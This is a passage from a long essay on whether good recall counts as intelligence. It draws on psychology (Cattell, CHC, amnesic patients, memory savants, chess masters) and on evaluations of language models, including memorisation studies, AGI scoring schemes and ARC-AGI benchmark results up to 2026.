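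Gignac and Szodorai's definition is more favorable to adults because it requires success at new goals, not fast learning. An adult who misses the last train in a strange town for the first time will usually cope better than a child, partly because the adult knows about taxis, hotels and maps. The definition is therefore closer to ordinary usage, but it also allows remembered knowledge to count towards intelligence, even when the situation is new.

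The two versions of the novelty view also differ about people who reason well but can no longer learn, such as some people with amnesia. Ng gives the example of a language model that answers problems correctly but can't learn anything more because its developers have fixed its internal settings. Ng still considers it intelligent in that domain. Ng treats what a system can do now and how well it can change as separate dimensions, and thinks Chollet measures only the second. In Chollet's terms, the fixed model is just a skill program, even if it solves problems that nobody foresaw. Under Gignac and Szodorai's definition, solving those problems would count as intelligence.

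They also argue that learning is only one of many abilities that psychologists include in intelligence. In one test, people briefly see two lines and say which is longer. This takes almost no knowledge or learning, and a typical adult needs to see the lines for only about 45 milliseconds. People who need less time tend to do better on more complex mental tasks, with a correlation of about −0.5 between viewing time and performance. This suggests that intelligence involves more than learning, though it doesn't prove that quick perception is part of intelligence.

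### What the definition says about memory

Chollet says his definition includes memory, along with fluid intelligence and assumptions about how to learn. It leaves out skill, which he calls the output of intelligence. So someone can accept the definition and still think a good memory makes a person more intelligent, as it did for Asha.

Facts that seem useless now may also help later. Chollet imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest behaviour that would have earned the most sweets so far. This child would be badly prepared for the future, which is why education includes so much that children can't use immediately. Gignac and Szodorai cite evidence that people with more prior knowledge learn new tasks better.

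Stored information is useful only if the learner retrieves it at the right time. Singh and colleagues found that the agents that learned least efficiently often had saved a relevant note or program but failed to use it. More efficient agents usually used what they had saved but still made mistakes, perhaps because the material was poor or they applied it badly. This suggests that poor recall can limit learning, though the study can't show that better recall would have made the weaker agents learn faster.

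Chollet offers his definition as a guide for people who want to build flexible machines. He says it isn't the "one true" definition of intelligence and doesn't need to win general agreement. It makes sense for those people not to reward stored answers, but that doesn't give everyone else a reason to stop calling a knowledgeable person intelligent. Gurevich accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the whole "sprawling" concept of intelligence reduces to it. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it was supposed to describe.

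## The view that knowledge is one part of intelligence

Psychologists who build intelligence tests have mostly given more credit for knowledge than people who hold the novelty view do. They treat knowledge as one part of intelligence, so a person with excellent recall is strong in that part but may be weak in the others.

Intelligence tests have included recall from the start. The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon built the first IQ test from tasks that children of a given age could usually do. According to Noba's *Intelligence*, a chapter in an online psychology textbook, a nine-year-old should be able to name the months in order, and a twelve-year-old should be able to name sixty words in three minutes. Reciting the months takes only recall, and Binet gave children credit for it, although by Choi's test nobody can know the months of the year.

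### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that what others called general intelligence was two abilities. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. The pharmacist who works out that two drugs are dangerous together mostly uses fluid intelligence, and the one who remembers it uses crystallised intelligence. Chollet uses the same distinction to separate intelligence from skill, whereas Cattell called both abilities intelligence.

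Cattell thought that people develop crystallised intelligence by "investing" their fluid ability in learning. How much they develop also depends on schooling, interest and time, so two people who reason equally well can know very different amounts.

The two abilities also change differently with age. Noba associates fluid intelligence with youth and says that crystallised intelligence increases over time, so older people tend to rely more on what they know. A 25-year-old who solves problems mostly by working them out and a 60-year-old who solves them mostly by remembering similar ones could be about equally good at handling the problems in their lives. If only fluid ability counted as intelligence, the older person would be less intelligent despite doing about as well.

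Crystallised intelligence is more than recall, however. A tester might ask how a clock and a ruler are alike. Almost every adult knows what both objects are, but few have memorised the answer that both measure things, so most have to work it out by comparing what they know about each.

### Knowledge and retrieval in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model

Cattell's student John Horn added more abilities to the original two. Separately, the psychologist John Carroll reviewed more than 400 sets of test results using factor analysis, a method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model combines their work. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

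*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. One of them, comprehension-knowledge, covers vocabulary and general information and is the closest to Cattell's crystallised intelligence. Domain-specific knowledge, quantitative knowledge, and long-term storage and retrieval are separate abilities on the list. The last of these is how well someone stores new information and recalls it, not how much they know.

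"Good recall" can therefore mean two things in this model. A pharmacist who has learned a thousand drug combinations over thirty years has a lot of domain-specific knowledge. A new colleague who learns fifty in an afternoon and can list them the next day is good at storage and retrieval, but knows far less.

The model is based on differences between people, so it is of limited use for defining intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai cite the psychologist Arthur Jensen's argument that general intelligence isn't a process inside one person, because nobody could detect it without comparing people. Likewise, the grouping of knowledge tests shows that people differ consistently in knowledge, but it doesn't establish whether knowledge is part of what "intelligence" means.

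Psychologists agree more about intelligence tests than about what "intelligence" means. Lloyd Humphreys defined it as a person's entire repertoire of acquired skills, knowledge and tendencies to generalise. A statement signed by 52 professors mentions reasoning, planning and learning quickly, but not knowledge. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as success at novel goals, yet the example hierarchy in their paper includes tests of general science information and geography. The questions on those tests might be new, but people mostly learned the answers at school.

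### Why Wechsler asked general-knowledge questions

David Wechsler, whose definition of intelligence includes dealing effectively with the environment, put a general-knowledge subtest called Information in his test for adults. He thought the range of what people know is a good indication of their intellectual capacity, as long as the questions avoid specialist subjects and cover things an ordinary person has had the chance to learn. Someone who has spent forty years around newspapers, maps and conversations has had many chances to learn roughly how far apart two famous cities are, so whether they learned it is some evidence of how they deal with their environment.

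Analyses of Wechsler's adult tests typically find that the Information subtest correlates with overall scores, or with the general factor behind them, at about 0.7 to 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always rose together in exact proportion, and 0 would mean they had no such relationship.

This is partly because Information counts towards the total. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between different ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. If a test had ten equally weighted subtests and every pair correlated at 0.475, each subtest would correlate at 0.73 with the total and at 0.65 with the other nine combined. So Information is about as good a guide to the total as a typical subtest would be, or slightly better. That is still surprising for questions that require hardly any reasoning during the test.

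One explanation, from Cattell's theory, is that people who reason well learn more from the same experiences. Another is that learning facts already involves reasoning. Nobody looks up most of the words they know, so they must have inferred the meanings from how other people used them. A third is that children with more schooling and more books learn more facts, and may also get better at the rest of the test. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Knowledge could also help directly with other subtests, since a problem is easier to reason about when all its words are familiar. Or something more basic could affect every subtest, such as how fast the brain processes information, which the psychologist Mike Anderson thought tied different abilities together.

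These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for recall. If knowledge is only a result of good reasoning, it is a sign of intelligence as grey hair is of age, and learning more wouldn't make anyone more intelligent. If knowledge helps people reason and deal with their environment, the case for calling it part of intelligence is stronger. The correlation alone can't show whether knowledge is a part of intelligence or only a sign of it.

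Memorising the subtest's answers would not help to decide the matter either. It would earn a person full marks without making them any better informed, because the questions are a small sample from a very large store of knowledge. Even someone who thinks knowledge is part of intelligence would have to discard that score.

### People who stopped forming new memories

If recall is a separate part of intelligence, a person should be able to lose it and keep the rest. The best-known evidence comes from H.M., an American with severe epilepsy. In 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the results in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957).

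Milner examined H.M. 19 months after the operation. H.M. gave the date as March 1953 and had already forgotten a conversation that ended just before he entered the room. He scored zero on learning pairs of unrelated words and did not improve with practice. His memory quotient, a score on a scale where 100 is average, was 67. But his IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, and Scoville and Milner found no loss of reasoning or abstract thinking. Losing his memory probably didn't make him cleverer, since his seizures had also become less incapacitating.

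The same paper describes other patients, including some whose hippocampus Scoville had left alone on one or both sides.

| Patient | Hippocampal region | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Damaged on both sides | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | Damaged on both sides | 122 | 70 |
| M.R. | Damaged on both sides | 123 | 81 |
| I.S. | Spared | 122 | 125 |
| E.G. | Removed on one side | 93 | 90 |

D.C., a doctor, told Milner that he had arrived at the hospital the night before, although he had been there for six weeks. He could still describe his medical training in detail. In the last two patients, memory and IQ matched closely, which suggests that brain surgery in general didn't cause the gap between them in other patients.

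H.M.'s IQ also changed little as he aged. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives it as 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 or 72. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) found that he was still severely amnesic but used what he could see and hear to compensate. If someone asked him the time of year, he looked at the weather, and he used people's accents to guess where they came from. Someone with a normal memory would have remembered, so in these cases H.M. had to reason more than other people and still gave worse answers.

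These cases show that a person can reason well without being able to store new facts. They show much less about recall as a whole, because H.M. hadn't lost what he learned as a child. He could still understand the questions, do arithmetic and remember general knowledge from before the operation. His short-term memory also worked, so he could keep a problem in mind while he solved it. An intelligence test consists of short tasks that don't depend on remembering the previous one, so a person with this kind of amnesia can still do well on it.

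People whose memory problems began in childhood can't rely in the same way on knowledge stored before the problems started. A patient called K.A., who went short of oxygen at birth, had complained of memory problems since childhood. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* reports an IQ of 97 and a memory quotient of 53. He must have learned a good deal to get an average IQ. In 1997 the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues had described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus who could barely remember the day's events but had learned to read and knew roughly as many facts as other people their age. Forgetting recent events is thus different from failing to learn facts.

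In semantic dementia, people gradually lose the meanings of words and their knowledge of ordinary things. John Hodges and colleagues described five such patients in 1992 and found that their ability to solve non-verbal problems was relatively well preserved. This is closer to a test of whether reasoning needs a store of facts, and solving puzzles made of shapes mostly doesn't seem to need one. The same test would be very hard to run with problems about history or medicine.

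Most studies of amnesia choose patients who have few other difficulties, which makes memory and intelligence look more separate than they would in a random sample. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients*, for example, tested seven people with an average IQ of 105 whose only problems were with memory. Such a group can show that intelligence sometimes survives amnesia, but not how often.

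In healthy people, memory and other mental abilities are less separate. Gignac and Szodorai describe a study in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. On days when a person was better than usual at holding and manipulating information in mind, they also tended to be better at remembering events. But the study included no tests of reasoning, so it doesn't show that memory and problem solving rise and fall together.

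A person can also keep the same IQ but achieve fewer goals than before. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a PhD student who had a verbal IQ of 116 after an illness damaged his hippocampus, but had to give up his degree because of his memory. D.C. couldn't find his way to bed. Under a goal-directed definition, these people had lost a great deal of intelligence, even though their IQ scores didn't show it. Someone who disagrees with that conclusion has a reason to prefer a definition that doesn't depend so directly on success.

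### People with exceptional recall

The opposite case is a person with extraordinary recall whose other abilities are ordinary or poor. Kim Peek, an American who helped inspire the film *Rain Man*, had memorized about 9,000 books, according to a 2005 article by Darold Treffert and Daniel Christensen. A 1988 test gave him an IQ of 87. Some of his subtest scores were far above average and others in the range of intellectual disability, and the test report concluded that the overall score didn't describe his ability properly.

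Peek had difficulty with abstract ideas. When his father asked him to lower his voice in a restaurant, he slid down in his chair. He presumably knew what each word meant, but he couldn't work out what his father wanted. He also couldn't button his clothes, though this may have more to do with how his unusual brain controlled movement than with intelligence.

The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, whom he called S., for almost thirty years. S. could repeat lists of 70 words or numbers, and could sometimes do so again more than fifteen years later. Luria once gave him a table of numbers with rows that ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6. S. memorised it as he would any other table and didn't notice the pattern. Someone with a worse memory would have looked for a rule, because a rule is easier to remember than the whole table. S. also had trouble forgetting,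 and tried to forget things by writing them down and burning the paper. Luria knew S. well, and his account doesn't depend on an IQ score.

Peek and S. show that a person can recall far more than almost anyone else without being similarly good at understanding or at finding patterns. Two people can't show that a better memory makes people worse at reasoning, and across the population good memory and good reasoning tend to go together. Memory champions are a more ordinary group. In 2003, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared ten people with superior memories, most of them competitors at the World Memory Championships, with ten other people. The memorisers didn't have exceptional intellectual ability. Like the students who trained themselves to repeat 80 digits, they had learned a skill, which for nearly all of them was imagining the items along a familiar route.

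### What chess masters remember

Chess masters have excellent recall too, but only for chess. William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a master, a good club player and a beginner in 1973. Each player looked at a chess position for five seconds and then tried to set it up from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the experimenters put the pieces on random squares, the master did no better than the others.

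Simon and Chase proposed that the master recognised a few familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, rather than remembering 16 separate pieces. Each group took up about as much of his short-term memory as a single piece did of the beginner's. They estimated that a master knows something like 50,000 of these patterns.

Three players is a very small sample, and the result for random positions was slightly too simple. Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments in 1996 and found that strong players usually remember a little more than weaker players even from random boards. A random position sometimes contains a familiar group of pieces by accident. The difference was still much smaller than for positions from real games.

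The experiment shows that the master's recall came from knowledge of chess rather than a better general memory. It doesn't show that this knowledge wins games, because nobody had to choose a move. Bruce Burns studied that question in 2004 using results from blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game and little time to think ahead. Blitz results predicted up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. This suggests that fast processes such as recognising positions make up much of chess skill, although blitz players still do some calculation, and players who are good at recognising positions may also be good at calculating.

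A master's patterns also differ from an endgame tablebase because a master can apply them to new positions, and most middle-game positions have never occurred before. General ability seems to contribute only modestly to chess skill. In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning and at 0.22 with comprehension-knowledge, neither of which measures a player's knowledge of chess.

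### Whether knowledge helps people do their jobs

Work is a better test of how well people achieve goals than a laboratory task, because they have to deal with many different problems over months or years. In a 1998 review cited by Noba, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter found that general intelligence was the best single predictor of how well people learn in job training. They estimated that general intelligence correlated with job performance at 0.51. Scores on tests of job knowledge correlated with performance almost as strongly, at 0.48.

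Schmidt, Hunter and Alice Outerbridge had already studied how ability leads to performance in 1986, by combining four studies of 1,474 people in total. The data included tests of general ability and job knowledge, supervisors' ratings and results on sample tasks from the job. They used path analysis, which assumes an order of causes and estimates how much each one contributes. Job knowledge had the strongest effect on the sample tasks. People with more general ability did the work better mainly because they had learned more about it, and experience also helped largely by increasing job knowledge.

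Cattell's investment theory would predict this. But path analysis can't prove that the assumed causal order is right. A mechanic who does good work may get harder repairs and learn more from them, in which case performance would also cause knowledge.

Later researchers have lowered the estimates. Employers normally have performance data only for people they hired. If everyone they hired had a high score, the correlation among those people will be smaller than among all applicants. Schmidt and Hunter corrected for this. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that such reviews had often corrected too much, especially in studies of employees hired without the test. Their new estimates were 0.31 for general ability and 0.40 for job knowledge. Other researchers, including In-Sue Oh, have replied that larger corrections are justified. In 2024, Sackett's group analyzed only data from this century,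 from 113 studies of about 40,000 people, and estimated the correlation for general ability at 0.22.

In the 2022 figures, job knowledge predicts performance better than general ability does. The comparison somewhat favors job knowledge, since employers can test it only when applicants have already learned something about the work. General ability may matter more for people who are completely new to the work.

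If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, these studies are good evidence for counting knowledge as part of it, but weaker evidence for counting recall alone. Answering a question in a job-knowledge test, such as what to do when a machine overheats, can require some thought as well as a stored fact.

### Giving knowledge a share of the score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the component view to machines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores machines on ten components adapted from the CHC model, each worth 10% of the total.

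Three of the ten are mostly about knowledge and memory. General knowledge covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning, for instance to remember today what someone said yesterday. Long-term memory retrieval is partly about fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and partly about not making things up, which includes recognizing when there is no answer to recall. For example, a system asked to describe the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign should respond that there was no such campaign.

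A system that was perfect at these three components and could do nothing else would score 30%. That seems a reasonable way to count recall as part of intelligence, but not all of it. In practice such a system is hard to imagine, because it would need to read or hear the question, and because other components, especially mathematics and reading and writing, also draw on stored knowledge.

OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge, 4 for retrieval and none for storage. It was a little like H.M., with a large store of old knowledge and no way to add to it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition "amnesia". They also say that developers hide weak memory by giving a system a very long text to work from or letting it search a database. They don't accept search as a replacement for memory.

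### Whether the weights are arbitrary

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are one of many possible choices. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting isn't neutral, because it amounts to a strong claim that all the abilities matter equally. A system that can't retain anything can't build on its experience, while a slow one can still learn. Reynolds suggests setting the weights partly by how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people and partly by how much other abilities depend on it. The last column below applies Reynolds's illustrative weights to GPT-5's results.

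| Component | GPT-5's result | Points with equal weights | Points with Reynolds's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90% | 9 out of 10 | 11.7 out of 13 |
| Memory storage | 0% | 0 out of 10 | 0 out of 7 |
| Memory retrieval | 40% | 4 out of 10 | 2.8 out of 7 |
| The other seven | varies | 44 out of 70 | 49.4 out of 73 |
| Total | | 57 | 64 |

GPT-5's score goes up under Reynolds's illustrative weights. Reynolds's main complaint was that equal weights penalize a system too little for having no lasting memory, but the illustrative weights reduce that penalty from 10 points to 7. Reynolds presents them as a starting point that other researchers could reasonably change. Still, the example shows how hard it is to turn a judgement about which abilities matter into weights.

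Human data can't settle the weights either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the CHC model was developed independently, in research on people, but the tests and weights for AI were chosen later. How closely knowledge goes with reasoning in people depends on how they learn, so a machine that learned from a large part of the internet could have a very different mixture of the two.

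Even if all abilities have equal weight, how much memory counts depends on how someone divides them up. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also lists ten faculties, but it groups knowledge of the world, memory for events and memory for skills into one faculty, memory, and treats learning as another. With equal weights, memory would get 10%, while Hendrycks and colleagues give its nearest equivalents 30%, though part of that is for learning. The 2026 list also counts forgetting outdated information as part of memory, so S. would not have got full marks.

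Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the parts at all, whatever their weights. An average lets a strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages:

average = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

Here the s's are the scores on n abilities, and p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean when p is −1. Someone who scores 90 on knowledge and 10 on reasoning gets 50, 30 and 18 respectively, while someone who scores 50 on both gets 50 in all three cases.

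Fourati's final score averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. In Fourati's version of the figures, GPT-5 drops from 58% on the ordinary average to 24% on this score, mostly because of its zero for storage. The exact number also depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With a number ten times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 13%.

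Under the component view, how much recall counts depends on how the scores are averaged. Perfect knowledge adds its full share to an ordinary average even if every other ability is missing. But with a geometric or harmonic mean and no adjustment for zeros, a system that had only knowledge would score zero, and so would a brilliant reasoner who knew nothing. H.M. might also score zero because of his amnesia, though that score is hard to reconcile with his IQ of 112.

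Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten results alongside the total. Burnell and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, propose a profile that compares a system with a sample of adults on each faculty, without adding the results together. Legg's earlier measure, universal intelligence, combined performance across all environments into a single sum. A profile doesn't require weights between abilities, but it can't rank the quiz champion and the problem-solver when each is ahead on something different.

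## Recall and generalisation in language models

It is often hard to tell whether a language model is more like the quiz champion or the problem-solver. The model is trained to predict the next word across a large part of everything people have written, and training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts well. When it answers a chemistry question correctly, it may have worked out the answer, or it may have recalled a solution from a website it was trained on. Block's machine could never exist, so it made little practical difference whether people called it intelligent. But people rely on language models every day and need to know how well they will handle problems that aren't on any website.

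In February 2024 Chollet described language models as "a big curve fit to a very large dataset". He said they worked by memorisation and interpolation, which means estimating an answer from the stored examples around it. "Memorization works, as long as you don't need to adapt to novelty," he wrote in a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. He added that being useful in a fixed set of known situations doesn't take intelligence. Someone who holds the performance view could accept this description and still call the models fairly intelligent, because many useful situations are known ones.

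### How much a model can store

Storage limits how much a model can recall. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured the models' capacity with random strings of symbols, which have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter.

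If larger models also store about 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 can store about 29 billion bits. It was trained on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, or roughly 500 for each bit it can store, so it can't be a lookup table for all its training text. But it could still store many facts. At 40 bits each, it would have room for about 720 million dangerous drug combinations, and a riddle that appears on thousands of websites has to be stored only once.

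Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. The models stored details of particular passages until they reached capacity. Given more text than they could hold, they stored less about each passage and began to generalise. Luria's subject S. may be an example of the reverse, since he could memorise a whole table of numbers without noticing its pattern.

### Looking for the answer in the training data

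The most direct way to check whether a model recalled an answer is to look for it in the training text, but companies rarely publish that text. Ruis and colleagues had access to some of it for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), they estimated how much each of five million documents had influenced the models' answers. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 37% for the larger. For simple mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero.

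The documents that mattered for mathematics tended to show a method, such as how to calculate a slope. So the models seemed to work roughly as a child does with long multiplication, remembering a procedure and using it to get an answer they hadn't stored. However, the five million documents were only a small part of the training data, and some of the answers may have been in the rest.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues checked whether models had memorised questions from MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems, using a test that doesn't require the training data. They gave models the first 60% of each question. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On problems published after its release, the Qwen model's rate was zero. Reproducing a question doesn't prove that the model also recalled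 the answer, but it makes a correct answer to that question poor evidence of anything other than recall.

### Changing the question

Another way to tell recall from generalisation is to change a well-known question so that its usual answer is wrong. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives an early example. For a few months after ChatGPT came out, it would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The usual trick question compares one kilo of each, and the model repeated the answer to that question.

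In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues made small changes to the wording of 279 hard mathematics problems so that the original method of solution no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the changed problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new problems were harder. The researchers also noticed models applying a method they had learned without checking whether it still suited the problem. A search for stored answers would miss this kind of recall, because the model has stored the method rather than the answer.

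Both models still solved most of the changed problems, which recall of the original answers can't explain. On the mechanism view, such tests are useful because they reveal something about how a model produces its answers. They can also be useful on the performance view, because a model that fails when a detail changes will achieve fewer goals. The pharmacist who reasons could be preferable on that view for the same reason.

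### Writing problems after the training has ended

A model can't have stored the answer to a problem that didn't exist when its training ended. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave several models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest, and human judges marked their proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 25% of the marks and every other model got less than 5%, although some of these models did very well on contests that require only a final number.

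This seemingly strong evidence for Chollet's description was out of date within about four months. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental models had scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems were also new.

Even new contest problems often resemble earlier ones, and a model that has read thousands of solutions has many methods to choose from.

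### Puzzles that knowledge shouldn't help with

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that stored knowledge would help as little as possible. According to Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, each puzzle usually shows three to five pairs of coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair. The solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, the rule is to draw a line between single blue squares and turn any rectangle it crosses blue. The solver has two attempts, and every square of the answer must be right.

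Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are hidden. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object, which people have from birth or acquire very early. *ARC-AGI Series*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains that even written English would give an unfair advantage to anyone who had already learned it. A solver still has to remember what symmetry is, but can't solve a puzzle by recalling a stored answer.

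Developers can partly get around this by training models on similar puzzles. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet said that a model trained on millions of puzzles like these would still be relying on memorisation, but admitted that this might work. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes new forms of contamination. One model's reasoning included the correct colour for each number in the grids, though the prompt didn't include this mapping. The model's training data presumably contained ARC puzzles.

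### How scores and costs changed

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero on the first version of Chollet's ARC-AGI test in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles. Chollet suspected that it searched through a huge number of possible chains of reasoning, a little like a chess computer. In January 2025 he wrote that passing the test showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", and so something beyond memorised skill, but gave little indication of how intelligent a system was.

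The stronger o3 result cost about $4,500 a puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% for about $12 a puzzle and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93% for $1.88. Workers recruited online solved an average of 77% of the public puzzles.

Some very small systems also did surprisingly well. CompressARC solved between 20% and 34% of the puzzles with only 76,000 parameters, which could store about 34 kilobytes at 3.6 bits each. It learned from each puzzle while solving it instead of training on a large collection beforehand, so hardly any of its success can have come from recall.

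The second version, released in March 2025, uses rules with several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. People who took it scored 60% on average. That year's competition limited computing power and allowed no internet access. The best entry scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, after its developers had made hundreds of thousands of practice puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues concluded that AI reasoning was still "knowledge-bound" and that the drop in scores between versions showed fundamental limitations.

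The 2026 competition makes that conclusion look premature. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles of the second version, and that three other teams passed 85%. The systems ran offline, so they couldn't look anything up.

The third version, *ARC-AGI-3*, came out in March 2026 and consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The table shows later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

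| Model | Date in 2026 | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores well above the average person on the second version and close to zero on the third. We can't tell from the scores alone whether training on many similar grids raised its score on the second version, or whether it is good at finding rules but bad at exploring.

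### What GPT-6 Astra did in the games

The performance of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, is better evidence of generalisation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. It kept notes on the rules of each game in a shorthand that it made up as it played. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

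Supporters of the novelty view should find this impressive, because the number of actions measures how much experience of a game the model needed. But Chollet's definition also accounts for what a system knew beforehand, and outsiders don't know how much OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games. Hiding the test games prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on similar ones.

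Under the efficiency view, the result depends on which resource is measured. Astra used fewer actions than people but much more money. Its best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. The same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts. Most of the $13 paid for people's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

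Chollet has partly changed his position. In an article he reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization". It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is much more open-ended. On a podcast summarised by Summify, Chollet said that AI coding agents succeed because a computer can check their work, and that their success doesn't necessarily mean they have more fluid intelligence. He also predicted AGI by 2030.

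These results also affect arguments about definitions. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concluded that the claim that AI had already reached general intelligence held up under a definition based on performance but not under one based on acquiring skills. Its evidence on the second definition included the 24% score in the 2025 competition. The two kinds of definition still measure different things, but that score is no longer evidence that AI meets only the first.

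### Memory during a game

Astra's score of 99.9% depended on a kind of recall. ARC Prize runs its games in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses that reasoning when it gets too long. Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard set-up. Later models also score higher with the adapter. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with it and 70.3% without it, and Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with it and 49.8% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard set-up, 81.2%.

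In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In one game, no leading model on the official list had got past the first of six levels, but GPT-5.6 solved all six with the new settings.

A model that keeps forgetting what it has worked out is in a similar position to H.M. These comparisons support the component view, because changing only the memory moved the scores by 30 points or more, but they don't suggest that recall is enough. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that saves confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses to files and rereads them later. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without any training on the test games. The files helped, but the agents had to discover the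 rules before they could save them.

ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. But the human testers could remember their earlier moves, so the adapter may be the fairer comparison with people.

### Factual recall with and without a search engine

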